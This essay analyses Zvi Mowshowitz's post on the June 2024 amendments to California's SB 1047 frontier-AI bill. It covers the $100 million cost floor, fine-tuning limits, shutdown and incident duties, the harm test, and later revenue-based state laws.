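# Zvi Mowshowitz's "SB 1047 Is Weakened" and the June 2024 amendments to California's AI safety bill

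## How the bill worked before June 2024, and what the post argues

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required companies training the largest AI models to check whether the models could help someone cause a catastrophe and, if so, to take precautions. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The State Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, and Economic Security California Action (2024), a sponsor of the bill, celebrated the margin the next day.

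On June 5, with the bill before the State Assembly, Wiener amended it. The next day, Zvi Mowshowitz went through the amendments clause by clause in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He concluded that one of them, a new condition that a model's training compute be worth more than $100 million (the cost floor), had severely weakened the bill, and that the others had made it clearer or better. Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter largely about AI. He broadly favoured the bill and had already published two long readings of it, one in February and another in the spring, when objections to it multiplied.

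The bill went through twelve versions, which the legislative tracking service LegiScan lists in *Bill Texts* (2024):

- February 7: introduced
- March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16: amended in the Senate
- June 5: amended in the Assembly (the changes Mowshowitz reviewed)
- June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22: amended again
- September 3: enrolled, meaning prepared in final form for the governor

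### One model under the Senate version

A company might plan to train a new language model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures how much computing power went into the model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), includes Wiener's reason for regulating by this total. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training FLOP, though its performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25 FLOP. Tests had found warning signs in them but no dangerous abilities, so it seemed sensible to start looking for such abilities in models trained with ten times as many FLOP.

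The company first has to work out whether it is training a "covered model", the bill's term for a model large enough to create duties for its developer. Its model qualifies at 2 × 10^26 FLOP because the Senate version set the threshold at 10^26. Training with less compute would not necessarily have exempted it. Under a second test, the equivalent-performance clause, a model was also covered if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Developers had no duties under the bill for models that met neither test.

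The bill also did not place these duties on people who adapted someone else's model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour, produced what the bill called a derivative model. The original developer kept some responsibility for derivatives. The Senate text did not limit how much extra training a derivative could receive, which turned out to be a defect.

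What the bill wanted developers to look for was a "hazardous capability". The term covered the ability to make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that produces mass casualties
- $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage by a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
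- other threats of comparable severity

An ability counted even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

A developer who could rule this out could claim a limited duty exemption, which lifted most of the bill's requirements. The June 5 print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the struck Senate wording alongside the new. The older wording required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications.

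Since there is no model to test before training, a developer could claim the exemption in advance by comparing the planned model with another model. The planned model would have to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks (standard performance tests) and have no greater general capability. The other model had to be one that already had an exemption, or one that the bill did not cover and that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then certified the basis for the claim, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a small office that the bill would create in the state's Department of Technology. A developer who turned out to be wrong in good faith could correct the error by reporting it within 30 days of the end of training and taking the model out of operation until it met the ordinary requirements.

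The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the Senate version in late May in *Thoughts on SB 1047*, expected exemptions by this route to be common because he thought the first models above 10^26 FLOP would lack hazardous capabilities. He thought only a handful of organisations, perhaps three, would be so far ahead that they had no safe model to cite. The rest could file the paperwork and proceed.

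Suppose the imaginary company is one of the three. It can still train its model, but before starting it must:

- secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- build in the ability to shut the model down promptly
- follow guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the federal standards institute, as well as industry best practice
- write a safety and security protocol, with tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat, give the Division a copy, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out

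A developer must also hold off training if an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms remains. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander, who generally supported the bill, wrote that this duty made less sense than the others because a developer can't test a model before training it and can only guess at the risks. He wanted the duty clarified.

When training ends, the company runs its tests. If it finds no problems, it can still claim the exemption and send the Division its methods and results. If it can't or doesn't claim the exemption, it must put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and may not release the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remains. It must then keep reviewing its safeguards, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and file a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, signed by its chief technology officer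 or someone more senior.

The bill could restrict open-weight models at the release stage. An open-weight developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Greenblatt read the bill as allowing a developer to publish the weights of any uncovered or exempt model, however large, but in practice not those of a model with hazardous capabilities, because others could strip out the safeguards. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff, though he also thought the bill set the bar for "hazardous" somewhat too low. A separate duty to shut models down applied only to computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Alexander called this wording a little ambiguous, but reported that Wiener's office had confirmed to the magazine *Asterisk* that it had the narrower meaning, so developers did not have to shut down copies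 that other people had downloaded.

Only the state Attorney General could enforce these duties, through a civil suit. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Courts could order a model's deletion only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat. The Division could issue guidance and collect certificates, but it could not block a release.

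### Why Wiener amended it

A coalition of trade groups under the California Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2024), wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26 that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would add confusion. The committee's analysis also quotes the coalition's objection to an earlier form of the exemption, called a "positive safety determination". The coalition argued that it left developers in a "catch-22", because they could not know a model was safe without training it and could not train it without first declaring it safe. The committee answered, correctly, that the bill required no such declaration. A developer had to determine whether it could make one, and if it could not, it could go ahead with precautions. The committee also noted that the equivalent-performance clause left unclear who would choose the benchmarks, and Wiener promised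 to make the definition clearer.

The wider public dispute began around the start of May. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a condensed version for *Asterisk* of his spring reading of the bill, Mowshowitz described a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack and sorted through them. Some were plainly false. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, had claimed in a call to action that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, claimed that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models, but it covered no existing open model.

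But Mowshowitz also acknowledged two real flaws in the bill and proposed a fix for each. Because there was no limit on how much further training a derivative model could receive, the original developer might be responsible for a far more capable system that someone else had built from its model. The test for hazardous capability compared a person who had the model with a person who had no covered model at all, a baseline that would become unrealistic as covered models became common in ordinary work.

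Through May the opposition grew to include startups and investors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) names the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Alliance complained that open-source developers would bear some responsibility for what others did with their models after downloading them. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called the proposal "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate the technology in a few big companies. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder, objected to perjury as a penalty for forecasts, because a judge and jury ten years later might see the risks of a general-purpose technology quite differently. His argument is better than the claims about police powers, but it overstates the legal risk. The certificate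 before training was optional and rested on a comparison with existing models, and perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

The governor was a further consideration. Gavin Newsom had recently signalled, Bloomberg Law reported, that he would veto any proposal that overregulated AI.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated May 20, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) asked for help in making the bill "as good as it can be" and promised a town hall, which he held on May 30. He announced there that a covered model would now have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to the newsletter Transformer, in *Wiener*. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. He also promised to specify that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and that developers would not be liable once someone else had substantially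 fine-tuned their model. Advocacy groups had pressed him to require licences for large models, and he said he had refused. The amendments followed six days after the town hall.

### The post

Mowshowitz left out reactions, partly to write quickly and partly to leave a clean reference point. Most of the post compares the old and new wording of individual clauses, with a short judgement under each comparison. At the end he sorts the changes into three categories.

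The largest group of changes is the clarifications, which cover shutdown, incident reports, the definition of harm and the standard for the exemption. Mowshowitz calls all of them good and says that in each case the new wording matches what he had already taken the old wording to mean. That is not quite true of the one he ranks highest, a new baseline for judging whether a model makes harm easier. In May he had listed the old baseline as one of the bill's two real problems and asked for a different one. The new baseline is therefore a correction, and he undersells it by grouping it with the clarifications.

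Mowshowitz calls the change to the fine-tuning rule "The Big Fix". Once someone else has fine-tuned a model with more than a quarter of the computing power used for the original, the result no longer counts as a derivative, and the new developer becomes responsible for it. This was close to his own proposal. He allows that the rule may need more work for odd cases, but he dismisses the view that any modification at all should end the original developer's responsibility, which he thinks amounts to wanting no rules for open models.

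Mowshowitz calls the raised threshold "The Big Flip", and the post's title refers to it. The amendments removed the equivalent-performance clause and added a cost floor, so the law would loosen as computing got cheaper instead of tightening as training methods improved. His objection relies heavily on the bill's exemption. Critics had worried that the bill would catch harmless models, but Mowshowitz thought the Senate version already prevented this, because a developer behind the frontier could qualify for the exemption by pointing to a safe model that was at least as capable. The cost floor therefore reduced the bill's coverage to solve a problem that, in his view, people had largely invented by misdescribing the exemption.

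Mowshowitz is less gloomy about the practical effect than his title suggests. He hopes the change will not matter much, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and a developer below that line could probably have claimed an exemption anyway. He also sees a benefit, since nobody could now seriously claim that the bill threatened academics or small businesses. Calling the bill "severely weakened" is hard to reconcile with hoping the change will not matter much, unless most of the damage comes in later years, when cheaper training might produce dangerous models for less than $100 million.

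Mowshowitz blames the change on "industry lobbyists and hyperbolic false claims", which he says made Wiener feel bullied. The timing is consistent with this, and Wiener later complained to an Assembly committee of "scare tactics" about tiny startups, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. But some of the pressure to narrow the definition came from people who weren't trying to defeat the bill. The Judiciary Committee had found the equivalent-performance clause unclear in April, and Greenblatt, who wanted the bill to pass, had suggested replacing it with a flat 10^26 limit. Neither had asked for a dollar figure, so the lobbying charge is more persuasive for the cost floor than for the deletion of the clause.

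Mowshowitz ended the post by asking whether opponents would admit that the bill was now better written and narrower, and tone down their rhetoric, or would repeat their old claims and look for new nitpicks. He accepted that there were still good reasons to oppose the bill, as long as they were based on the amended text. He expected to find out how opponents would respond within "the coming days and weeks".

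## The coverage threshold: from computing power alone to computing power and $100 million

Mowshowitz's "Big Flip" is a change to the definition of a covered model. The Senate version covered a model if it met either the 10^26 FLOP threshold or the equivalent-performance clause, which set a 2024 performance standard judged by the usual benchmarks. The Legislature's June 5 text covers a model only if its training uses more than 10^26 FLOP and that much computing power costs more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assesses them at the time of training. From January 2026, the dollar threshold would rise each year with California's consumer price index.

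The old test would have covered smaller and smaller training runs over time, because it held performance fixed at a 2024 level and researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The new test holds a sum of money fixed, so the FLOP needed to reach it rise as compute gets cheaper.

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a quarter of what it was in 2024, and that compute prices fall until $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The old test would then cover models from about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP upwards, while the new one would start at 2 × 10^26, eight times higher. A model just under the new threshold would perform about as well as one that needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

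The old clause would have been hard to apply in 2024, though, because developers had no published model above 10^26 FLOP to compare theirs with and would have had to guess how well one would perform. The first such model in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, who wanted the clause removed, also distrusted benchmarks because a developer can raise its scores without making a model much more capable in general. In the week of the amendments, MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described industry critics' worry that the clause might cover smaller and smaller models over the years.

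### What 10^26 FLOP costs

The cost floor has no effect while 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million, because any model that meets the compute threshold also meets the cost threshold. It starts to matter once $100 million buys more than 10^26 FLOP. The minimum training compute for a covered model is therefore 10^26 FLOP or the amount that $100 million buys, whichever is larger.

The standard chip for training large models in 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 FLOP per second when each number is stored in 16 bits. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes an average of 40 percent of that speed. One chip then does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $1.44 per chip-hour, that costs $100 million. If the price is lower, a model can pass the computing threshold but cost too little to be covered.

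| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $100 million buys | Smallest covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| $4 | $278 million | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

Mowshowitz cites a much lower figure, $70 million, from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Clark also assumed an H100 at 40 percent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour. But he assumed 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's speed and which some laboratories had begun to use. That halves the chip-hours to 35 million and raises the hourly price at which training would reach the $100 million floor to $2.88.

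Clark then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which brought his total to $104 million. That allowance makes sense in a company's budget, but it is less clear that it would count under the bill, which priced only the computing power that went into the model. Clark's note gives $119 million for the older A100 chip, while the post gives $110 million. Even the $119 million depends on a generous assumption of 60 percent utilisation, which Clark based on what he called anecdotal evidence. At the 40 percent he used for the H100, the A100 figure would be $178 million.

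The estimates vary because the amendment left a gap. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour rather than selling FLOP, so someone has to convert between the two, and the amendment did not specify a chip, a precision or a rate of utilisation. A developer with a model just above 10^26 FLOP could have reached a figure on either side of $100 million without being obviously unreasonable. Mowshowitz noted that the $100 million floor added some complexity, but he had little sympathy for a company that trained right up to the line to avoid safety requirements.

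Using average cloud prices did at least stop a company with its own data centres or a large discount from using its low costs to escape coverage. The amendments set the penalties in a similar way, which Mowshowitz liked because it ruled out "Hollywood Accounting".

### Prices since the post

Mowshowitz forecast that the cost of 10^26 FLOP would probably fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks two prices that can be used to test this forecast. The first is an average across the cloud market, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and more closely matches the bill's wording. The second is the price of a one-year contract, which is closer to what a serious buyer pays. The table applies the arithmetic above to both prices, using the midpoint of the contract range, and ends with a transaction price from EconoTimes'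 *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Period and measure | H100 price per hour | 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit | 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024, market average | $4.77 | $331 million | $166 million |
| April–June 2024, one-year contract | $2.35 | $163 million | $82 million |
| October–December 2024, market average | $3.91 | $272 million | $136 million |
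| October–December 2024, one-year contract | $2.00 | $139 million | $69 million |
| October 2025, market average | $2.84 | $197 million | $99 million |
| October 2025, one-year contract | $1.70 | $118 million | $59 million |
| March 2026, market average | $2.80 | $194 million | $97 million |
| March 2026, one-year contract | $2.35 | $163 million | $82 million |
| October 2026, transactions | $2.74 | $190 million | $95 million |

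The forecast was wrong by the bill's own measure, average market prices, at which 10^26 FLOP still cost at least $136 million at the end of 2024. It cost less than $100 million for a developer who trained at 8-bit precision on a one-year contract, but that was already true when Mowshowitz wrote.

He also expected compute to keep getting cheaper, as did most of the market, but prices for one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to surging demand for AI services. Nvidia's newer B200 is now a better chip to price. It is rated at a little over twice the H100's speed and averaged $3.68 an hour in SemiAnalysis' April 2026 figures. At the same 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP on B200s would cost about $114 million at 16-bit precision and $57 million at 8-bit. On the lowest of these estimates,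 the $100 million floor would have raised the minimum to about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. On the others, it would have raised the minimum little or not at all.

Mowshowitz wrote, "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," but for most of the two and a half years since, it would still have determined which models the bill covered.

The largest models are far above both thresholds. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour, that much compute costs around $350 million at 8-bit precision or $700 million at 16-bit. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had capital costs of $35 billion, 350 times the $100 million threshold, although a data centre outlasts any single training run. In 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by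 the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80.

But some very capable models used much less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 was competitive with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before, on many benchmarks. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

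### "Severely" or "mildly" weakened

A reader called Akash, commenting on the post, said that "mildly weakened" would be more accurate. He had always taken the bill to be about frontier systems, and it still covered the companies that mattered most: Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models, a law that covers only those models will still cover the first dangerous ones. Akash granted that this reasoning fails in the long run, when $100 million or less might be enough to train a dangerous model.

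Greenblatt also thought the change "isn't that bad". In May he had proposed a flat threshold of 10^26 FLOP, partly for simplicity and partly to guarantee that covered models are expensive. He admitted then that better algorithms might one day make a 10^25 model hazardous. He addressed that problem in his comment on the post, arguing that if money converts into capability at all efficiently, the first hazardous model should be very expensive, unless it arrives very soon or follows a sudden leap in algorithms.

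If the first hazardous model is very expensive, it will probably be a long time before anyone can build one for $100 million. By then AI may already have transformed the world, and if it hasn't, the government will have had time to respond. Greenblatt was more worried about the other two possibilities, though he thought them fairly unlikely. In either case, he expected the main task would be getting the government to act fast, whatever was in SB 1047.

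A lot depends on how long that delay is. DeepSeek's V3 is one piece of evidence that it can be short, at least for matching the general performance of a leading model. Neither model was hazardous in the bill's sense, so the case doesn't refute Greenblatt. But if the same thing happened with a model that could help build a biological weapon, the state might have only months to pass a new law. SB 1047 as amended would have covered the first developer and none of the cheap imitators. This is the best argument for "severely", and Mowshowitz only hints at it. He says that uncovered models will grow stronger and hopes this won't matter because someone else will already have trained a bigger model, but that would not make a dangerous cheap model safe.

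The best argument for the cost floor is that any fixed threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 and concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising their thresholds. A cost floor raises the threshold automatically as computing gets cheaper. The old clause would have covered even more models, since its 2024 standard of performance gets easier to reach every year. Mowshowitz's answer in June was that developers of harmless models could claim the limited duty exemption. The Assembly removed that exemption two weeks later, so the old clause, had it remained, would have put the full set of duties on a growing number of ordinary models.

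The cost floor seems to weaken the bill only "mildly", at least through 2026. Deleting the equivalent-performance clause weakened it more, because only that part of the definition could have covered a capable model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The post conflates the two changes and directs most of its indignation at the dollar figure.

### Who could move the threshold

The June 20 text partly addressed the problem of an outdated threshold by having the Frontier Model Division set the FLOP threshold by regulation from 2027 and review it every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing, explains that the number might prove too high or too low. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP might become dangerous as data and designs improved, or models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless, in which case testing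 them all would overwhelm the Division.

The Division could not change the $100 million threshold, however. The committee wrote that the legislature might have to change it if training a model with 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

This meant the new power could narrow the bill much more than it could widen it. Suppose the Division had decided that 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, was the right level. At $2 an hour and 16-bit precision, a 10^25 model costs about $14 million. The smallest model above the $100 million cost floor would use 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the threshold below that would not cover any more models. Mowshowitz's later *Guide to SB 1047* also notes that the FLOP threshold could only remove models from the bill's coverage.

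The final text kept this arrangement. The copy in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives the state's Government Operations Agency power over the FLOP threshold, and Inside Global Tech confirms that the agency could not adjust the dollar figure.

### Revenue instead of training cost

Three states have since passed laws on frontier AI, and all have moved away from using the price of a training run as a threshold. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated by size, but California's SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, still defines a frontier model by size. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, sets the line at 10^26 FLOP, with no cost floor or equivalent-performance clause. That total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The law also defines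 a "large frontier developer" as one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the most duties, but according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), some obligations apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. As the legislature first passed it in June 2025, the act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It applied to developers who had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. It also partly addressed the problem of cheap successors. A model made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, could count as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million and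 the original was a frontier model. That threshold was low, slightly below the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's V3.

None of these cost tests survived. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how an amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, has the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53, in nearly identical words. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as sharing a framework and largely the same definitions. It adds that a federal draft would go further by applying a revenue threshold to "frontier developers" in general.

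A revenue test is much easier to apply than a cost floor, because companies already calculate their revenue and nobody has to decide what a chip-hour costs or how many binary digits to assume. It also removes the drift that upset Mowshowitz, in which developers fell out of coverage as compute got cheaper. Cheaper compute now brings more developers over the 10^26 FLOP line. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could spend $500 million training a model and still avoid the duties reserved for large developers, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it in full. And under the California and New York definitions, a model that stays below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, regardless of its performance or its developer's wealth.

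## The clauses the post welcomed: fine-tuned models, shutdown, the harm test and the exemption

Mowshowitz liked the rest of the June 5 amendments, which mostly concerned how far a developer's responsibility for a covered model extended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed rewriting most of these amendments for its June 18 hearing, and the new wording entered the bill on June 20.

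### Fine-tuned models

The Senate version set no limit on further training, so original developers could be held responsible for other people's work. A company could also avoid the bill by taking any existing model, training it for ten times as long and calling the result a derivative, which carried no duties for its maker. Greenblatt expected courts to handle such cases sensibly but still wanted the text fixed.

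The June 5 text set the limit at 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model, which is 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 2 × 10^26. If another company fine-tunes the model with less compute than that, the original developer is still responsible for the result, but if it uses more, the new company is responsible. At $2 per chip-hour and 16-bit precision, 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $69 million, so the original developer could be responsible for a model that another company had spent tens of millions of dollars changing.

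The new company can't tell whether it has passed the limit without knowing how much compute went into the original model. The amendments therefore required developers who let others fine-tune their models to provide enough information to work this out. Mowshowitz paraphrased the duty as "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four." Companies don't always publish that figure, and the privacy committee had to rely on leaked specifications when it discussed GPT-4's training.

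The new company has duties only if its model is a covered model, which requires more than 10^26 FLOP, but it remained unclear whose training counts toward that threshold. If both companies' training counts, the model in the example was trained with 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and is covered. If only the new company's training counts, the total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP and nobody is responsible for the model. Counting both is the more natural reading, because the definition depends on how much compute went into the model and not on who supplied it. The committee removed the doubt by making heavily fine-tuned models covered models in their own right.

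It also replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In the spring Mowshowitz had proposed a limit of 25 percent or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower, but the June 5 text left out the cap. For very large models this made a big difference:

| Compute used for the original model | Fine-tuning limit on June 5 | Fine-tuning limit on June 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
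| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

The committee wasn't confident in its own limit, because it doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others might retrain it with almost a third as much compute as the original training. According to the leak, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The comparison is loose, since a change in behaviour could mean anything from a new tone to the loss of the model's safeguards. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the limit from 2027.

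The California Chamber of Commerce wanted responsibility to rest with the user who intended harm. Mowshowitz objected that if the developer's responsibility ended at the first modification, a developer could publish a dangerous model behind safeguards that anyone could cheaply remove. In a harder case raised in the spring, a developer leaves chemistry out of a model and someone else trains it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that if a little fine-tuning is enough, the original developer has done most of the work. This is less convincing when the fine-tuner supplies the dangerous knowledge, though he also noted that the model would have to help substantially more than the manuals alone.

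The committee found a loophole that the post had missed. Most duties applied only to nonderivative models, and even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, no matter who owned it. So a developer could copy its own model onto other machines and argue that the copy was exempt. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

In August Wiener added a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that nobody who spent less than this would have a developer's duties, and that no agency could change the figure. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. A company's own fine-tuning also had to reach the limit, because an open model might already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release.

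In his August *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz presumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, which would make the dollar threshold the binding one. That now looks wrong, because that much compute would cost about $17 million at the April 2026 price of Nvidia's B200 chips, even at 8-bit precision.

The August change also seems to have introduced a drafting error. Under the bill's final text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model, although cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove safeguards. Mowshowitz took the original developer to be responsible for such copies, which is surely what the drafters meant. A court might have agreed, since the bill also covered harms that the original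 model had "materially enabled".

### Shutdown and incident reports

The California Legislature's June 5 text replaced the ambiguous "a person" in the shutdown duty with the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence granted to everyone on the same terms, the kind open-weight developers commonly use. Without that exclusion, the definition would still have covered a downloaded copy running on a large rented cluster.

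The amendments limited incident reports in the same way. A developer had to report incidents affecting its covered model and any derivatives in its own custody, control or possession. If someone stole the weights, the developer still had to report the theft, but not what the thief did with them. The amendments also deleted a requirement to report "in the most expedient time possible", leaving only the 72-hour deadline. The post doesn't mention this deletion.

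Mowshowitz welcomed these changes as clarifications but disliked the underlying policy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the duty to shut down a dangerous model is least effective for open-weight models, where it may be most needed. He described the limits as a free exception for open models that "actually undermines the safety purpose".

A reader called Tenoke replied that the exception "doesn't seem that bad". Tenoke argued that open release might help a bad actor get a cutting-edge model, but it would also give good actors outside the top five companies earlier access, and researchers could use the weights for testing and safety work. Tenoke also expected open models to stay a little behind the best closed ones and therefore be fairly safe.

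These are good reasons to allow open release, but they don't solve the problem that released weights can't be recalled. Being a little behind the frontier makes a model safe only while the frontier itself is safe, or if defenders use the delay well. The bill's main protection against a dangerous open model was the rule against releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an open-weight developer who misjudged that risk could not undo the release.

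The Chamber of Commerce called the new exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The wording was indeed hard to interpret, because it relied on a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". The privacy committee replaced it with a short list: the training of a covered model, the model itself and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware they used instead of the model. The final text specified that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

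A later frontier AI bill before the same committee had a weaker shutdown provision. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, rather than be required to have that capability.

### The harm test

In the Senate version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced it, a model had a hazardous capability if it enabled a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The June 5 text added "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" after "covered model".

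The test compares someone who has the model with someone who doesn't. Under the old wording, the second person had no covered model even for ordinary work such as payroll, so almost any useful model might seem to make a large crime easier. Under the new wording, the second person can use any covered model that qualifies for an exemption, so a model is hazardous only if it makes such a crime easier than the exempt models do.

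This was close to what Mowshowitz had asked for in the spring, and he credits Charles Foster, a critic of the earlier wording, with pointing out the effect. Mowshowitz had not wanted the test to depend on whether the harm would be harder to cause without one particular model, because two companies selling models equally good at attacking power grids could each argue that the criminals would otherwise have used the other's. Under the June 5 test, neither company could make that argument, because neither model qualifies for an exemption.

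One reader, a model evaluator, worried that the new baseline would keep rising. Evaluators normally compare a model's help with what someone could get from resources such as web search. If the comparison also includes every earlier model that nobody has classified as dangerous, each release makes the test easier for the next model to pass. The evaluator was already fairly confident that some published open-weight models gave bad actors a little help.

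If each new model makes a biological attack 10 percent easier than the last, and 10 percent isn't "significant", then after ten models the attack is 2.6 times as easy and no model has failed the test. The exemption required a safety margin, but the margin was measured from the same baseline, which shifts with each new model. Mowshowitz's approval makes sense if the earlier models are harmless, but the evaluator argues that small errors in judging them would accumulate.

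The new wording was also circular. A model qualified for an exemption if it had no hazardous capability, but whether it had one depended on which models qualified. For the first covered model that could help someone build a weapon, either answer would be consistent. If it qualifies, the second person in the comparison can use it too, so it gives the first person no advantage and has no hazardous capability. If it doesn't qualify, the second person can't use it, so it does have one. A court would presumably have chosen the second answer, but Mowshowitz's spring proposal avoided the problem by referring to *other* covered models known to be safe.

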